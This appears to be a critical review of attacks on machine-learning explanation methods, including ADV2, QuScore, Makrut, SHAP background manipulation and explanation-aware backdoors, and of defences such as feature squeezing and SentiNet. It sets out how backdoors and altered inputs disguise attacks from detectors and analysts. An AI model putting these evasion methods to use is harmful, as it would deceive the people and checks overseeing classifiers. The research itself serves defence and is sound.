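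Zhang and colleagues suggest that explanation methods miss so much because each one captures only a single aspect of the network. MASK measures how the output responds to changes in the image but leaves out the layers in between, while CAM uses a late layer and leaves out how the output responds to the image. An attacker therefore only has to make that one aspect look normal.

Some methods do tie the map to the output. Integrated gradients, for example, adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image, often a blank one, to the real image. Its scores sum to the difference in output between the two. If $m_\circ$ and $m_*$ are the maps of the clean and attacked images, computed for the same label and from the same baseline, then

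$$|f(x_*)-f(x_\circ)|=\Big|\sum_i\big(m_*[i]-m_\circ[i]\big)\Big|\le\sum_i\big|m_*[i]-m_\circ[i]\big|,$$

where $f$ is now the probability of that label. A large change in the output therefore forces some change in the map. Zhang and colleagues prove a closely related bound and offer it as a reason why gradient-based methods resist ADV2 better than others.

They acknowledge that this protection is weak. If an attack raises a label's probability from 0.05 to 0.95, the scores must change by at least 0.9 in total. But a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so an average change of 0.00002 per pixel is enough, which is too small to see in a heat map.

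### Checking the image instead of the map

Since the heat map can look normal, a defender can examine the image instead. Zhang and colleagues tried a check called feature squeezing, which simplifies the image by reducing the number of brightness levels or smoothing away detail. It then runs the classifier on both versions and flags the image if the outputs differ too much. Simplifying the image often destroys an attack's finely tuned changes but usually doesn't change the label of an unaltered photograph. The table shows the share of attacked images that the check caught on ResNet.

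| Simplification | Ordinary attack | ADV2 against MASK | ADV2 against RTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 brightness levels | 92.3% | 84.1% | 94.0% |
| 8 brightness levels | 72.7% | 89.2% | 88.3% |
| Local smoothing | 97.3% | 98.6% | 99.0% |
| Non-local smoothing | 52.3% | 74.7% | 75.3% |

The check detected ADV2 about as well as the ordinary attack, and did better on ADV2 in seven of the eight comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. Controlling the heat map therefore did not help the attacker evade the check, which does not use the heat map. However, an attacker who knows about the check can adapt ADV2 to evade it, and an adapted version lowered detection to between 3% and 52%. The comparison also lacks a false-positive rate, which a hospital would need to decide whether to stop every flagged scan.

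Newer detectors follow the same approach. *FeatureLens* (2025) trains a small classifier to recognise attacks from features of the image, with an emphasis on kinds of attack absent from its training data. A disguised heat map would not directly affect such a detector, but the adapted version of ADV2 gives reason to distrust any detection rate measured on attackers who did not know about the detector.

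### Asking a second explanation method

An attack built against one explanation method usually fails against another. Zhang and colleagues built attacks against each of the four methods and then explained the same images with the other three. The table gives the average difference per pixel from the clean map, with the ordinary attack in the last column for comparison.

| Map drawn by | Attack on gradient | Attack on CAM | Attack on MASK | Attack on RTS | Ordinary attack |
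|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| RTS | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

The second method's map is usually about as far from the clean one as it would be under an ordinary attack. An attack built against MASK moves the RTS map much further from the clean one, with a difference of 0.74 compared with 0.22 under an ordinary attack. Attacks built against CAM transfer best, reducing the difference for RTS from 0.22 to 0.13.

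Subramanya and colleagues also found that the attack partly transfers between explanation methods. They made patches to evade Grad-CAM, then tested them with a method that slides a small black box over the image and records where the label's score drops. The patch's share of the heat fell from 80% to 32%. That is still four times what an even spread would give a patch covering 8% of the picture, although the researchers describe the patch as hidden in both maps.

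This is a good reason to run several explanation methods, as Zhang and colleagues propose, but the table measures each map's distance from the clean image's map, and a hospital wouldn't have the clean image. Staff would have to compare different methods' maps of the same suspicious image. Those maps also disagree on unaltered images, and the experiments don't show how much disagreement is normal. An attacker can also add a term to the objective for every method in use. The experiments don't measure how much harder that makes the search, so the benefit of a second method is clearest when the attacker doesn't know which one it is.

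Another possibility is to change what the heat map explains. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) notes that many methods explain the score of one label at a time. A small change can raise a losing label's score without altering the output, and a map of only the winning label may miss it. The proposed map instead explains the model's choice among all the labels. It is mainly meant to counter models trained to give misleading maps, so it is only indirectly relevant to altered images.

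### Training the explanation method on attacks

Zhang and colleagues also tried to close the gap by training the explanation method on attacked images. They call this adversarial interpretation distillation. It works on RTS because RTS is itself a neural network with weights to train. Alongside the usual training, the network minimises

$$\ell_{\text{aid}}=-\big\|g(x)-g(\mathcal{A}(x))\big\|_1,$$

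where $\mathcal{A}(x)$ is the image after an ADV2 attack. The minus sign rewards the network for drawing clearly different maps for the clean and the attacked image. Training thus makes the map more sensitive to changes in the classifier's behaviour, whereas many other defences try to make maps more stable.

After this training, ADV2 could no longer produce a map close to the clean one, and maps of unaltered images stayed almost the same. The new maps also changed more when random noise caused the classifier to make mistakes. A warning signal should behave this way, but the evidence covers only one explanation method. The plain gradient method has no separate weights to train, so a provider that uses it would have to retrain the classifier.

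Adversarial training, a common defence against ordinary attacks, also affects heat maps. It trains the classifier on attacked images with their correct labels. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) analyses very wide two-layer networks and very small changes to the image. In that limit, the training favours classifiers whose gradient scores have a small sum of absolute values, which pushes many scores towards zero and makes the map sparser and easier to read. But sparseness alone doesn't stop an attacker from choosing where the few bright spots fall.

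### Attackers who can only send queries

An attacker needs complete knowledge of the system to use ADV2, so providers can protect their models by keeping them secret, but later attacks weaken that protection. In *Towards Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Interpretable Deep Learning Systems*, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2022) describe their work as the first attempt to attack a classifier and its explanation method without access to the inside of either. Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues (2023) later presented QuScore, another black-box attack, in *Microbial Genetic Algorithm-based Black-box Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems*.

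QuScore starts with images that fool a model the attacker owns. It makes them with AdvEdge, a relative of ADV2. *Interpretations Cannot Be Trusted* (2022) introduced AdvEdge, which changes only the edges in a picture. The attacker sends the images to the target system, reads the scores it returns, and combines and varies the images until one succeeds. This search doesn't use the explanation method, so the attack relies on the images' effect on the heat map carrying over from one classifier to another.

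Abdukhamidov and colleagues tested QuScore on 3,000 images, four classifiers and two explanation methods, CAM and the gradient. It changed the label in 95% to 100% of cases. It needed an average of 53 to 480 queries, depending on the classifier and the images, but the median was five. A provider could notice hundreds of near-identical submissions in its logs but would probably overlook five.

Their success rate includes any wrong label, whereas ADV2 had to produce a particular one. It also does not take the map into account, which they assessed separately. The median overlap with the clean map was above 0.8, though results for CAM were less consistent on two of the classifiers. Gradient maps were easier to preserve than CAM maps here, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found, so it is too early to call either method safer.

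The one visible sign of a QuScore attack is the classifier's low confidence. The classifiers' average confidence in the wrong label was only 0.41 to 0.58, while every clean image in the test scored above 0.6. A clinic that sends all low-confidence images to a second reader would catch many of these attacks, but the researchers expect that an attacker could raise the confidence by searching for high confidence directly.

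QuScore still succeeded in 81% to 100% of cases against systems that clean up every image before classifying it, for instance by smoothing or compressing it. This is consistent with the results for feature squeezing, because these systems relied on the cleaned image alone, while feature squeezing compares it with the original and treats a difference as a warning.

*Breaking the Illusion of Security via Interpretation* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2025) extends the attack to vision transformers, a newer kind of classifier that divides an image into patches and weighs the patches against one another.

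### Changing the heat map and leaving the label alone

Some attackers may want the label to stay correct. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) describes a system that correctly finds pneumonia in a chest X-ray and highlights the affected part of the lung. An attacker alters the X-ray so that the diagnosis stays the same but the heat map highlights an irrelevant area. The radiologist may then doubt a correct diagnosis and delay treatment. The attacker aims to discredit the output or mislead its reader. This isn't fairwashing, because there is no biased decision to hide.

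In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered a photograph of a dog so that its heat map matched that of a cat. They made another heat map that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". Their objective follows the general form for attacks that keep the output and alter the explanation, and uses squared distances in both terms. They tested each of six explanation methods on 100 images. Every label stayed the same, and the forged maps closely resembled their targets.

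Dombrowski and colleagues trace the weakness to curvature. All the images that get the same score from a classifier form a surface, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it swings the gradient round while the score stays fixed. Consider a score that is constant along a circle. A step of length 0.1 turns the perpendicular by about 6 degrees on a circle of radius 1, but by 57 degrees on a circle of radius 0.1. With $h(p)$ as the gradient at image $p$, scaled to length 1, they prove

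$$\|h(p)-h(p_0)\|\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,p_0),$$

where $d$ is the distance between two images along the surface and $\lambda_{\max}$ is its strongest curvature.

The bound suggests smoothing the surface's sharp bends, which arise because many networks use a function with a kink at zero. Dombrowski and colleagues replace this function with a rounded version when they compute the heat map and keep the original network for the label. This largely restored the original heat maps of manipulated images, and attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps had much less effect. The remedy addresses attacks that change the map, whereas a joint attack that disguises a changed diagnosis is meant to keep the map the same.

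More recent evidence is less clear-cut. Babadi and Karimipour attacked CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and measured the effect on heat maps that show how well each part of an image fits a phrase. The attack hardly changed the label probabilities, but the attacked map still shared 62% to 71% of its most highlighted patches with the clean map on ImageNet, and 84% to 93% on a second collection, Flickr30k. These results fall well short of supporting their conclusion that an attacker can manipulate such maps arbitrarily. When they removed the part of the objective that steers the map, the highlighted patches changed slightly more, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from the steering.

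They also report that the shift appears under three other explanation methods, which would count against Zhang and colleagues' finding of poor transfer. But their evidence is only example pictures, and they acknowledge that those three methods give diffuse, unreliable maps for CLIP even on clean images.

Sound recordings are also vulnerable. In *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026) studied detectors that label a song as real or AI-generated and produce a heat map of the moments and frequencies behind the label. For 100 recordings, they searched for added noise that would distort the heat map without changing the label, using only frequencies and volumes that louder sounds in the music should mask. A forger whose song had been correctly flagged could use this attack to make the label look baseless.

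Scores on standard measures of sound quality stayed high, though no human listeners took part. Dense rock and electronic tracks were easier to attack than sparse classical and acoustic ones, which have less sound to hide the noise. Of the three detectors, the Audio Spectrogram Transformer was the easiest to manipulate and SpecTTTra the hardest. Kitłowski and colleagues conclude that attention-based models, which include transformers, are more vulnerable to steering than convolutional ones. Their results don't support this as a general rule, because SpecTTTra is also attention-based and resisted better than the convolutional detector.

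Feature squeezing is poorly suited to attacks of this kind because it checks whether the label changes when the input loses detail, and here the label is correct both before and after. A defender would have to compare the heat maps of the original and simplified inputs, and would need to know how much those maps differ for inputs that haven't been attacked.

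## Attacks of both kinds on security classifiers, and a re-test in 2025

Malware detectors and network monitors work mostly on tables of features, such as the length of a web address or the number of failed logins. Their explanations go to a security analyst, who decides whether to act on an alert. *Black Box Attacks on Explainable Artificial Intelligence(XAI) methods in Cyber Security* (Kuppa and Le-Khac, 2020) presents an attack on such systems that needs no access to the classifier's internals, and tests it on three security datasets.

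The attack has two versions. The I-attack targets only the explanation, while the CI-attack also compromises the classifier, according to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Applications in Cyber Security* (2022). "C" stands for "classifier" and "I" for "interpreter", another word for the explanation method.

### What each version gains an intruder

Suppose a detector flags a malicious program because it encrypts files. Under an I-attack, the alert still appears, but the explanation shown with it is something trivial, such as the file's size. The intruder hopes the analyst will dismiss the alert as a false alarm. Mia and Pritom (2025), in *Explainable but Vulnerable*, describe this danger for correctly flagged threats and give the example of an analyst who needs a sound reason before taking down a suspicious website. The attack works only where a person decides whether to act on the alert,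 because a system that automatically blocks every flagged file would block this one too.

Mia and Pritom define a CI-attack as one that makes the detector classify the program as harmless and also alters the explanation. This makes it a redirecting joint attack, the kind that Noppel and colleagues judged more practical for malware. Analysts rarely look at files labeled harmless, so an attack on the output alone will often be enough. The explanation matters when an analyst does look, perhaps during a spot check or because another tool has raised an alarm. If the explanation lists only ordinary features, the analyst has a reason to close the case.

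The intruder may not need to control the whole explanation. Noppel and colleagues, who also planted a backdoor in an Android malware detector, point out that analysts in some fields can review only a limited number of features, such as the ten most relevant. Moving the telltale feature to eleventh place would then hide it from the analyst as effectively as removing it.

### The search and its published success rate

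Mia and Pritom describe the attack as a search in two steps. The attacker first uses a small dataset to estimate what ordinary inputs and ordinary explanations look like. The second step looks for the smallest change $d$ to the input that solves

$$\min_d\ \Delta_{\text{decision}}+\Delta_{\text{explanation}}+\text{penalty}.$$

The two $\Delta$ terms are Kullback–Leibler divergences that measure how far the output and the explanation are from the attacker's targets, and the penalty discourages large changes. In an I-attack, the target output is the original output.

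Kuppa and Le-Khac report that both versions of the attack succeeded. Mia and Pritom quote a success rate of at least 97.5% for the I-attack on 1,000 samples from Drebin, a malware collection, but no rate for the CI-attack.

### The 2025 re-test

Mia and Pritom re-ran six published attacks on four public datasets. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression, a set of boosted decision trees and two neural networks. Accuracy before any attack ranged from 75% for logistic regression on the intrusion data to 99.9% for a neural network on the phishing data. They also picked one "protected" feature in each dataset for the attacks to hide.

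| Data | Harmless records | Malicious records | Feature to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages | 134,850 | 100,945 | Whether the address uses HTTPS |
| Malware | 140,849 | 75,503 | Subsystem, a field with six categories |
| Network intrusions | 5,273 | 4,264 | Whether any login failed |
| Online shops | 561 | 579 | Whether the web domain is young |

The "protected" features here are technical, though the term usually refers to features such as race or gender, and a detector has good reason to use some of these technical features. Every harmless page in the phishing data uses HTTPS, an encrypted web connection, so any page in the data without it is phishing. Of the shops with a young domain, 85% are fraudulent, compared with 14% of the rest.

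The re-test is therefore more about hidden reliance on a feature than about discrimination. A vendor could still want to hide such reliance. About half of the phishing pages also use HTTPS, so a buyer who learned that a detector relies on the absence of HTTPS might worry that it would miss those pages.

Whether an attack succeeded depended largely on who could carry it out. Four of the six require control over the model or over how the explanation is made, and these mostly hid the chosen feature. Mia and Pritom usually describe the attacker in these cases as a dishonest auditor, but a party with that much control over the explanations is a provider in the sense used here. The other two attacks, which anyone who can submit an input could attempt, mostly failed.

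### Hiding a feature from inside the system

One inside attack, a model that gives different outputs for probes than for real records, worked on every dataset and with every type of model. The other three each interfere with a different part of the system.

The output-shuffling attack starts from a model that ignores the protected feature. A wrapper compares cases with neighbouring scores and swaps some of them in favour of one group. Neighbouring scores tend to be close, so each swap changes little. On the phishing data, SHAP ranked HTTPS second among the features of an openly biased boosted-tree model, with an average absolute SHAP value of 0.1. For the shuffled model, it ranked HTTPS last, with a value near zero.

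However, those two rankings come from different models. The openly biased model learned to use HTTPS directly, whereas the shuffled model uses it only to decide on swaps. The fall from 0.1 to zero is therefore partly due to the shuffled model depending less on HTTPS. Mia and Pritom also tried two variants that swap scores more aggressively, and SHAP showed the protected feature's true role in both. The attack seems able to hide a slight bias, but these results don't suggest that it could hide a strong one.

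*Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations* introduced Makrut, an attack on LIME that exploits the difference between a model's probabilities and its labels. If a detector flags everything above a probability of 0.5, its provider can lower one case from 0.95 to 0.60 without changing the label. LIME fits its linear model to the probabilities, so the explanation can change a great deal. The provider retrains the detector with one penalty for wrong outputs and another for the distance between LIME's explanation and the one the provider wants.

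On the intrusion data, Makrut cut the average relevance of failed logins from 0.35 to 0.14 and moved the feature from first place to third. The detector's F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, also fell from 82.1 to 76.9. Because F1 depends only on the labels, the attack must have changed some of the detector's outputs, and an auditor with a record of the old outputs could notice.

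An analyst reading the top three features would also still see the sensitive feature. Mia and Pritom's formal definition of a fairwashed explanation requires a sensitive feature's importance to be close to zero, but 0.14 is 40% of the original value.

They suggest that the loss came from having more categorical features, which LIME handles in its own way. Their feature counts don't support this. The intrusion data has only three categorical features. The phishing data has ten and the shop data nine, yet the F1 score stayed about the same on both.

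### Choosing the comparison group

SHAP explains a case by comparing it with a set of background records, which the provider chooses. The biased-sampling attack manipulates this choice and leaves the model and its outputs unchanged. It gives each candidate record a weight to shrink the protected feature's average score, with a penalty if the chosen set drifts too far from the original data.

A linear model shows why this works. If the model gives a feature the weight $w$, the feature's average SHAP score is

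$$w\,(\bar x-\bar b),$$

where $\bar x$ is the feature's average in the records under audit and $\bar b$ its average in the background set. Suppose the weight on a failed login is 2, and 60% of the audited records contain one. The provider can then set the score by choosing the background, as these invented numbers show.

| Background records with a failed login | Average score for failed logins |
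|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 |
| 60% | 0 |
| 80% | −0.4 |

Mia and Pritom found consistent effects on all four datasets, strongest with the versions of SHAP made for linear models and for neural networks. Their example is a logistic regression on the intrusion data, where the importance of having a failed login fell by 200% and changed direction. Taken literally, a 200% fall leaves the score as large as before but with the opposite sign, which is the change from the first row of the table to the last. Someone reading the sign would draw the wrong conclusion, even though the feature would look just as important in a ranking by score size.

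Mia and Pritom had created the protected yes-or-no feature from the number of failed logins, which stayed in the data and was the top feature in this test. An analyst would therefore have seen failed logins in the explanation regardless of the yes-or-no feature's score. With two other versions of SHAP, one for decision trees and one for any kind of model, the protected feature's importance stayed stable while the scores of other features changed.

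### The attacks open to an intruder

The rebuilt I-attack succeeded on four of the 50 samples (8%) from the shop data. It failed on all 50 samples from each of the other three datasets. It was also slow, taking about two minutes per sample on the shop data and 27 minutes on the malware data.

A sample of 50 is small, but an attack that truly worked 97.5% of the time would practically never fail 50 times in a row. With no successes in 50 attempts, the true success rate on a dataset is probably below 6%.

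The cause must lie in the reconstruction or the data. Kuppa and Le-Khac's paper came without code, so Mia and Pritom programmed its core steps themselves, using other datasets and a single type of neural network. They counted an attack as successful if the output stayed the same and the explanation came within a divergence of 0.05 of its target, but they don't say whether the original study applied the same threshold. A run on Drebin would have helped to show whether the reconstruction was faulty or the attack doesn't carry over to new data. The re-test shows that one team could not rebuild the attack at its published strength, but it does not refute the 97.5%.

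The four successes are doubtful. Mia and Pritom allowed the attack to change only numerical features, and in the one success they present, it changed the lengths of the domain name and its ending to fractional values. Because these lengths must be whole numbers, an attacker would have to round them, which might undo the attack. Similarly, Noppel and Wressnegger note that two of their formal results on robust explanations may not hold for categorical and discrete features.

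But a lack of numerical features cannot fully explain the failures. The attack never succeeded on the malware data, which had 28 numerical features, compared with three in the shop data.

In the same example, the order of the features hardly changed. Mia and Pritom measure this with Spearman's rank correlation,

$$r_s=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the number of places that feature $i$ moved and $n$ is the number of features. A value of 1 means that nothing moved. The correlation here was 0.975, about what three or four swaps between neighbours would produce among the shop data's twelve features. An explanation can meet the target and still keep nearly its old order if the target resembled the original to begin with.

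The other attack an intruder could use comes from earlier work by Baniecki and Biecek. It alters a record with a genetic search, which varies and recombines candidate changes and keeps the best. In an example from the malware data the correlation was 0.92, and elsewhere it was between 0.95 and 1. Some altered values were also far outside the normal range. Mia and Pritom call the attack very ineffective, but they gave the search far fewer rounds on neural networks than on the simpler models.

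A correlation near 1 can also hide an important change in the ranking. The malware data has 29 features. If an attack moved the most important one to eleventh place and each feature it passed moved up by one, the squared rank changes would sum to $10^2+10=110$ and the correlation would still be 0.973. An analyst who reads only the top ten would no longer see the feature that mattered most. Mia and Pritom's example shows no such shift, but the correlation alone could not have ruled one out.

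All six attacks try to keep the output unchanged, so the study contains no evidence about CI-attacks. The I-attack's poor results don't indicate how well a CI-attack would do, because a CI-attack has to change the label to a wrong one instead of preserving it, which could make the search easier or harder.

### Defences

Mia and Pritom name a defence for each of the six attacks in their overview, but in their discussion they say that reliable defences exist for only two and that nobody has proposed one for the other four.

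| Attack | Who can carry it out | Defence named | Reliable, according to Mia and Pritom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that treats probes differently | Provider | Filtering the data | Yes |
| Biased sampling | Provider | Comparing outputs on background and random records | Yes |
| Output shuffling | Provider | Several explanation methods | No |
| Makrut | Provider | Decentralised training | No |
| Genetic search | Anyone | Retraining on attacked inputs | No |
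| Black-box I-attack | Anyone | Retraining on attacked inputs | No |

Their own experiment suggests that the defence they name, running several explanation methods, does not work against output shuffling. They explained the shuffled models with LIME and a second version of SHAP, and both gave results similar to those of the first version, so a second method would only have made a misleading explanation look confirmed. Running several methods did help against the probe-sensitive models of Slack and colleagues, because a model built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP.

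To check for biased sampling, an auditor compares the model's outputs on the background records with its outputs on a random sample of the original data. A statistical test is then used to judge whether the background could plausibly be a random sample too. The auditor needs the original data and the background records that the provider really used, because a provider that used a biased set would pass if it handed over an unbiased one.

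Mia and Pritom suggest federated learning as a defense against Makrut. In federated learning, several parties train a model together without pooling their data, so no single party can easily rewrite it. This could protect a group of hospitals or banks from a dishonest member, but it offers little to the customers of a company that trains and sells its own detector, because the company would have to adopt the defense against itself. An auditor might have more success fitting LIME to the labels instead of the probabilities, because Makrut aims to leave the labels unchanged, but the re-test did not include this.

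The study does not measure how well retraining defends against the two input attacks, but these attacks were so weak that there was little to defend against. Mia and Pritom also cite Fidel and colleagues, who used patterns of SHAP scores to tell altered inputs from normal ones. Such a detector could catch an attacker who changes only the output, but it relies on the same scores that an I-attack or a CI-attack tries to control.

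## Backdoors that change the label and steer the explanation

Whoever builds a model can prepare a joint attack by training a backdoor into it. An ordinary backdoor changes only the label when the trigger is present. In *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors* (2023), Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger trained backdoors that also control the explanation.

The attacker might be a company hired to train the model, someone who offers it for download, or an intruder who replaces a model already in use. The victims are the provider, who runs the model without knowing about the trigger, and the analysts who read its explanations. Once the model is running, the attacker only has to add the trigger to an input. Altering inputs one at a time is much slower. Noppel's doctoral thesis, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (2026), reports that altering ten images to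 produce chosen explanations took about 90 seconds on a graphics card.

Noppel credits Viering and colleagues with a 2019 backdoor that changed only the explanation, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov with a 2021 disguising backdoor meant to evade a detector. The 2023 work added the redirecting version and compared all three.

### One loss, three objectives

The attacker starts with a well-trained model and continues training it on a mixture of clean images and images with the trigger. For each image $x$ with label $y$, the training minimises

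$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{CE}(x,y;\theta)+\lambda\,d\big(h(x;\theta),\,r_x\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $L_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy for the label. The second term is the distance between the model's current explanation $h(x;\theta)$ and a target explanation $r_x$. The coefficient $\lambda$ balances the two terms.

For a clean image, $y$ is always the true label and $r_x$ is the original model's explanation. A buyer who tests the model on clean images therefore sees nearly normal labels and explanations. The three attacks differ only in their targets for images with the trigger.

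| Attack | Target label | Target explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | The true label | A pattern that the attacker chooses |
| Redirecting | A label that the attacker chooses | A pattern that the attacker chooses |
| Disguising | A label that the attacker chooses | The original model's explanation of the same image without the trigger |

Suppose a photograph of a dog contains the trigger. The first attack keeps the label "dog" but produces a false heat map. The second changes the label to "automobile" and also produces a false heat map. The third changes the label to "automobile" but keeps the heat map the photograph would normally have. The first attack is not fairwashing here because these experiments involve no bias.

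A backdoor is harder to notice than a model that always gives misleading maps. *DiffGradCAM*, for example, describes models trained to highlight the edges of the image, and an auditor could notice this on ordinary photographs.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Noppel and colleagues tested the attacks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They attacked three explanation methods, which were the gradient, Grad-CAM, and Relevance-CAM, which traces the output back through the network's layers to weight the patterns it detected. The original model labelled 91.9% of the test images correctly. The backdoored models all labelled between 90.9% and 92.1% of clean images correctly, so an accuracy test would not have exposed them.

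The table gives results for images with the trigger. In the first two attacks, the target explanation was a bright square. "Distance" is the mean squared error between the displayed map and its target.

| Explanation method | Explanation only: correct labels | Distance | Redirecting: attack success rate | Distance | Disguising: attack success rate | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 81.6% | 0.12 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% | 0.61 |
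| Grad-CAM | 89.3% | 0.04 | 100% | 0.03 | 99.9% | 0.11 |
| Relevance-CAM | 88.8% | 0.06 | 100% | 0.03 | 99.8% | 0.12 |

The attack success rate measures only how often the model gave the chosen label, so we need the distance to judge how closely the maps match. For Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM, the researchers rescaled every map to mean zero and variance one, which makes the distance $2(1-r)$, where $r$ is the correlation between the two maps. Identical maps have a distance of 0 and unrelated maps a distance of about 2. The disguised Grad-CAM maps were close to the honest ones, since a distance of 0.11 corresponds to a correlation of 0.94.

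Leaving the label alone was harder than changing it. The explanation-only attack lowered accuracy by about three percentage points for Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM and ten for the gradient, whereas the redirecting attack produced its chosen label every time and matched the square more closely. A likely reason is that the explanation-only model has to tell ten kinds of object apart while producing an explanation unrelated to them. The redirecting model can give the same label whenever it detects the trigger. The disguising attack supports this account, because it almost always changed the label even though its target explanation differs for every image.

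The gradient was the hardest explanation method to control. Its maps are made of scattered bright points, which are difficult to turn into a solid shape. Noppel and colleagues say the disguised gradient maps still look very similar to the originals, but they did not test this with other people.

The redirecting attack was also tested with two other targets, because an analyst would probably be suspicious of a bright square. One was a blurry, meaningless pattern, which might lead an analyst to conclude that the explanation method had failed and set the image aside. The attack reproduced this pattern almost exactly for Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM. The other target was the unmanipulated explanation map with its values inverted, so that important areas looked unimportant. With either target, the model gave the chosen label in at least 99.4% of cases.

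The attack was less successful at producing inverted maps. The researchers also trained models with a second distance measure, based on structural similarity, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images. A distance of 0 means the images are identical, and 0.5 means they have no structural similarity. The inverted Grad-CAM maps were 0.10 from their target, but the inverted gradient maps were 0.50 from theirs, so for the gradient the attack changed the label but failed to produce the intended explanation.

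The same problem affects an experiment with four triggers in one model, each meant to produce a different shape in the heat map. Noppel and colleagues call the result nearly flawless on visual inspection, and the model labeled 85% to 91% of the images with a trigger correctly. But the figures around 91% mostly come from gradient models trained with structural similarity, whose maps were again about 0.5 away from their targets. These models probably still gave correct labels because they had not learned the false explanations.

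The label results also held on a German traffic sign dataset with 43 classes, where the original model was 98.4% accurate. The redirecting attack succeeded in at least 99.9% of cases and the disguising attack in all of them. The explanation-only attack kept 96% to 98% of the labels correct, so it does not always reduce accuracy as much as it did on CIFAR-10.

### Why images favour disguise

A heat map shows where a model found its evidence, but not what the evidence was. If the map highlights the main object in the picture, it looks plausible beside many different labels. A disguising attack uses this ambiguity and gives every image its own natural-looking map. A redirecting attack with one fixed target produces the same map for every image with the trigger, and someone who kept a record of the explanations could notice the repetition.

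As with the skin lesions, the danger is greatest when nobody checks the image itself, because anyone who looks at it can tell a dog from an automobile.

### Why malware favours a red herring

With malware, a disguised explanation would still list malicious features beside the label "harmless", so the attacker needs a red herring.

Noppel and colleagues tested a redirecting attack on 129,728 Android apps, about a tenth of them malicious. They trained the detector on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from 2015 and 2016. The trigger was a set of entries that a malware author can add to an app without affecting how it runs. The target explanation was a list of the ten features most common in harmless apps.

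The detector classified every malicious app with the trigger as harmless, an attack success rate of 100%. On average, 99.9% of the ten features shown were on the chosen list. In one example, the explanation without the trigger included permission to draw over other windows and a call that reads the phone's location from the mobile network. With the trigger, ordinary features such as internet access replaced these.

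The backdoor also had some effect on clean apps. On average, about nine of the ten top features stayed the same. The F1 score fell only slightly, from 0.679 to 0.672, even though the kind of mistakes the model made changed.

| Detector | Malicious apps caught | Share of alarms that were correct | False alarms per 100 malicious apps in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 66% | 36 |
| Backdoored, average of ten runs | 81% | 57% | 60 |

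The last column follows from the other two. The researchers say that the backdoored models favour the harmless label, but the models flagged more apps and raised more false alarms, which suggests the opposite. A buyer might notice the change if they knew how the original detector performed, but with only the backdoored version they would have nothing to compare it with.

Because the target list is fixed, nearly every malicious app with the trigger gets the same ten features as its explanation, while honest explanations usually vary from app to app. A company could look for the attack by searching its records for identical lists, but the study did not test how often harmless apps would also produce them.

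### Choosing the explanation later

All these backdoors fix the target explanation, or the rule for producing it, during training. Noppel also describes a composite attack, first published in 2025, that lets the attacker choose the explanation after training. The attacker tampers with part of the training data so that the trigger changes the label, then alters each image to control its explanation.

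This attacker needs full knowledge of the finished model but doesn't need to control its training. Noppel reports that the composite attack is about as effective as the other backdoors. The attacker can choose a separate, believable explanation for each image, or skip this step when nobody is likely to check the explanation.

In the backdoor version of Makrut, the attack on LIME, the trigger shifts LIME's explanation to highlight the opposite corner of the picture. According to Noppel, an attacker can set up Makrut attacks through the training data alone.

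### Looking for the trigger in the heat map

An ordinary backdoored model relies on the trigger to produce its false label, so a heat map often highlights the trigger. Several defences depend on this. *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense* (2024) describes a defence that uses Grad-CAM to decide where in an image to search, on the assumption that the trigger has the largest weight. Das et al. (2026), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, apply a similar idea to language models by looking for words that dominate the model's attention and gradients.

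Noppel and colleagues tested their disguising backdoor against two such defences. The first, SentiNet, cuts out the area that Grad-CAM highlights and pastes it onto clean images. If the model then switches many of them to the same label, the pasted area is probably a trigger.

The area SentiNet cut out overlapped with the trigger by 62% to 74% for an ordinary backdoor, depending on how much of the heat map SentiNet used. The overlap was below 1% for the disguising backdoor, so SentiNet was pasting pieces of the original object onto the clean images.

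The researchers then trained a classifier to separate clean from triggered images using SentiNet's measurements. It was right at least 99% of the time for the ordinary backdoor. For the disguising one, it was right only 56% to 65% of the time, which is too close to the 50% expected from guessing to be much use in practice.

The other defence, Februus, repairs images instead of rejecting them. It removes the highlighted area and uses a second network to paint over the gap. This reduced the ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100% to 6.3%, but the disguising backdoor still succeeded at least 99.9% of the time. In both cases, the repainting lowered accuracy on clean images by about seven percentage points.

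### Using a second explanation method or adding noise

A backdoor trained against one explanation method may fail against another, just as an altered image may. Noppel and colleagues tested this with the explanation-only attack. The table gives the average distance between the displayed map and the false target, so a high number means the forgery failed.

| Map drawn by | Attack on gradient | Attack on Grad-CAM | Attack on Relevance-CAM | Attack on all three |
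|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.12 | 2.32 | 2.31 | 0.05 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.52 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| Relevance-CAM | 1.61 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

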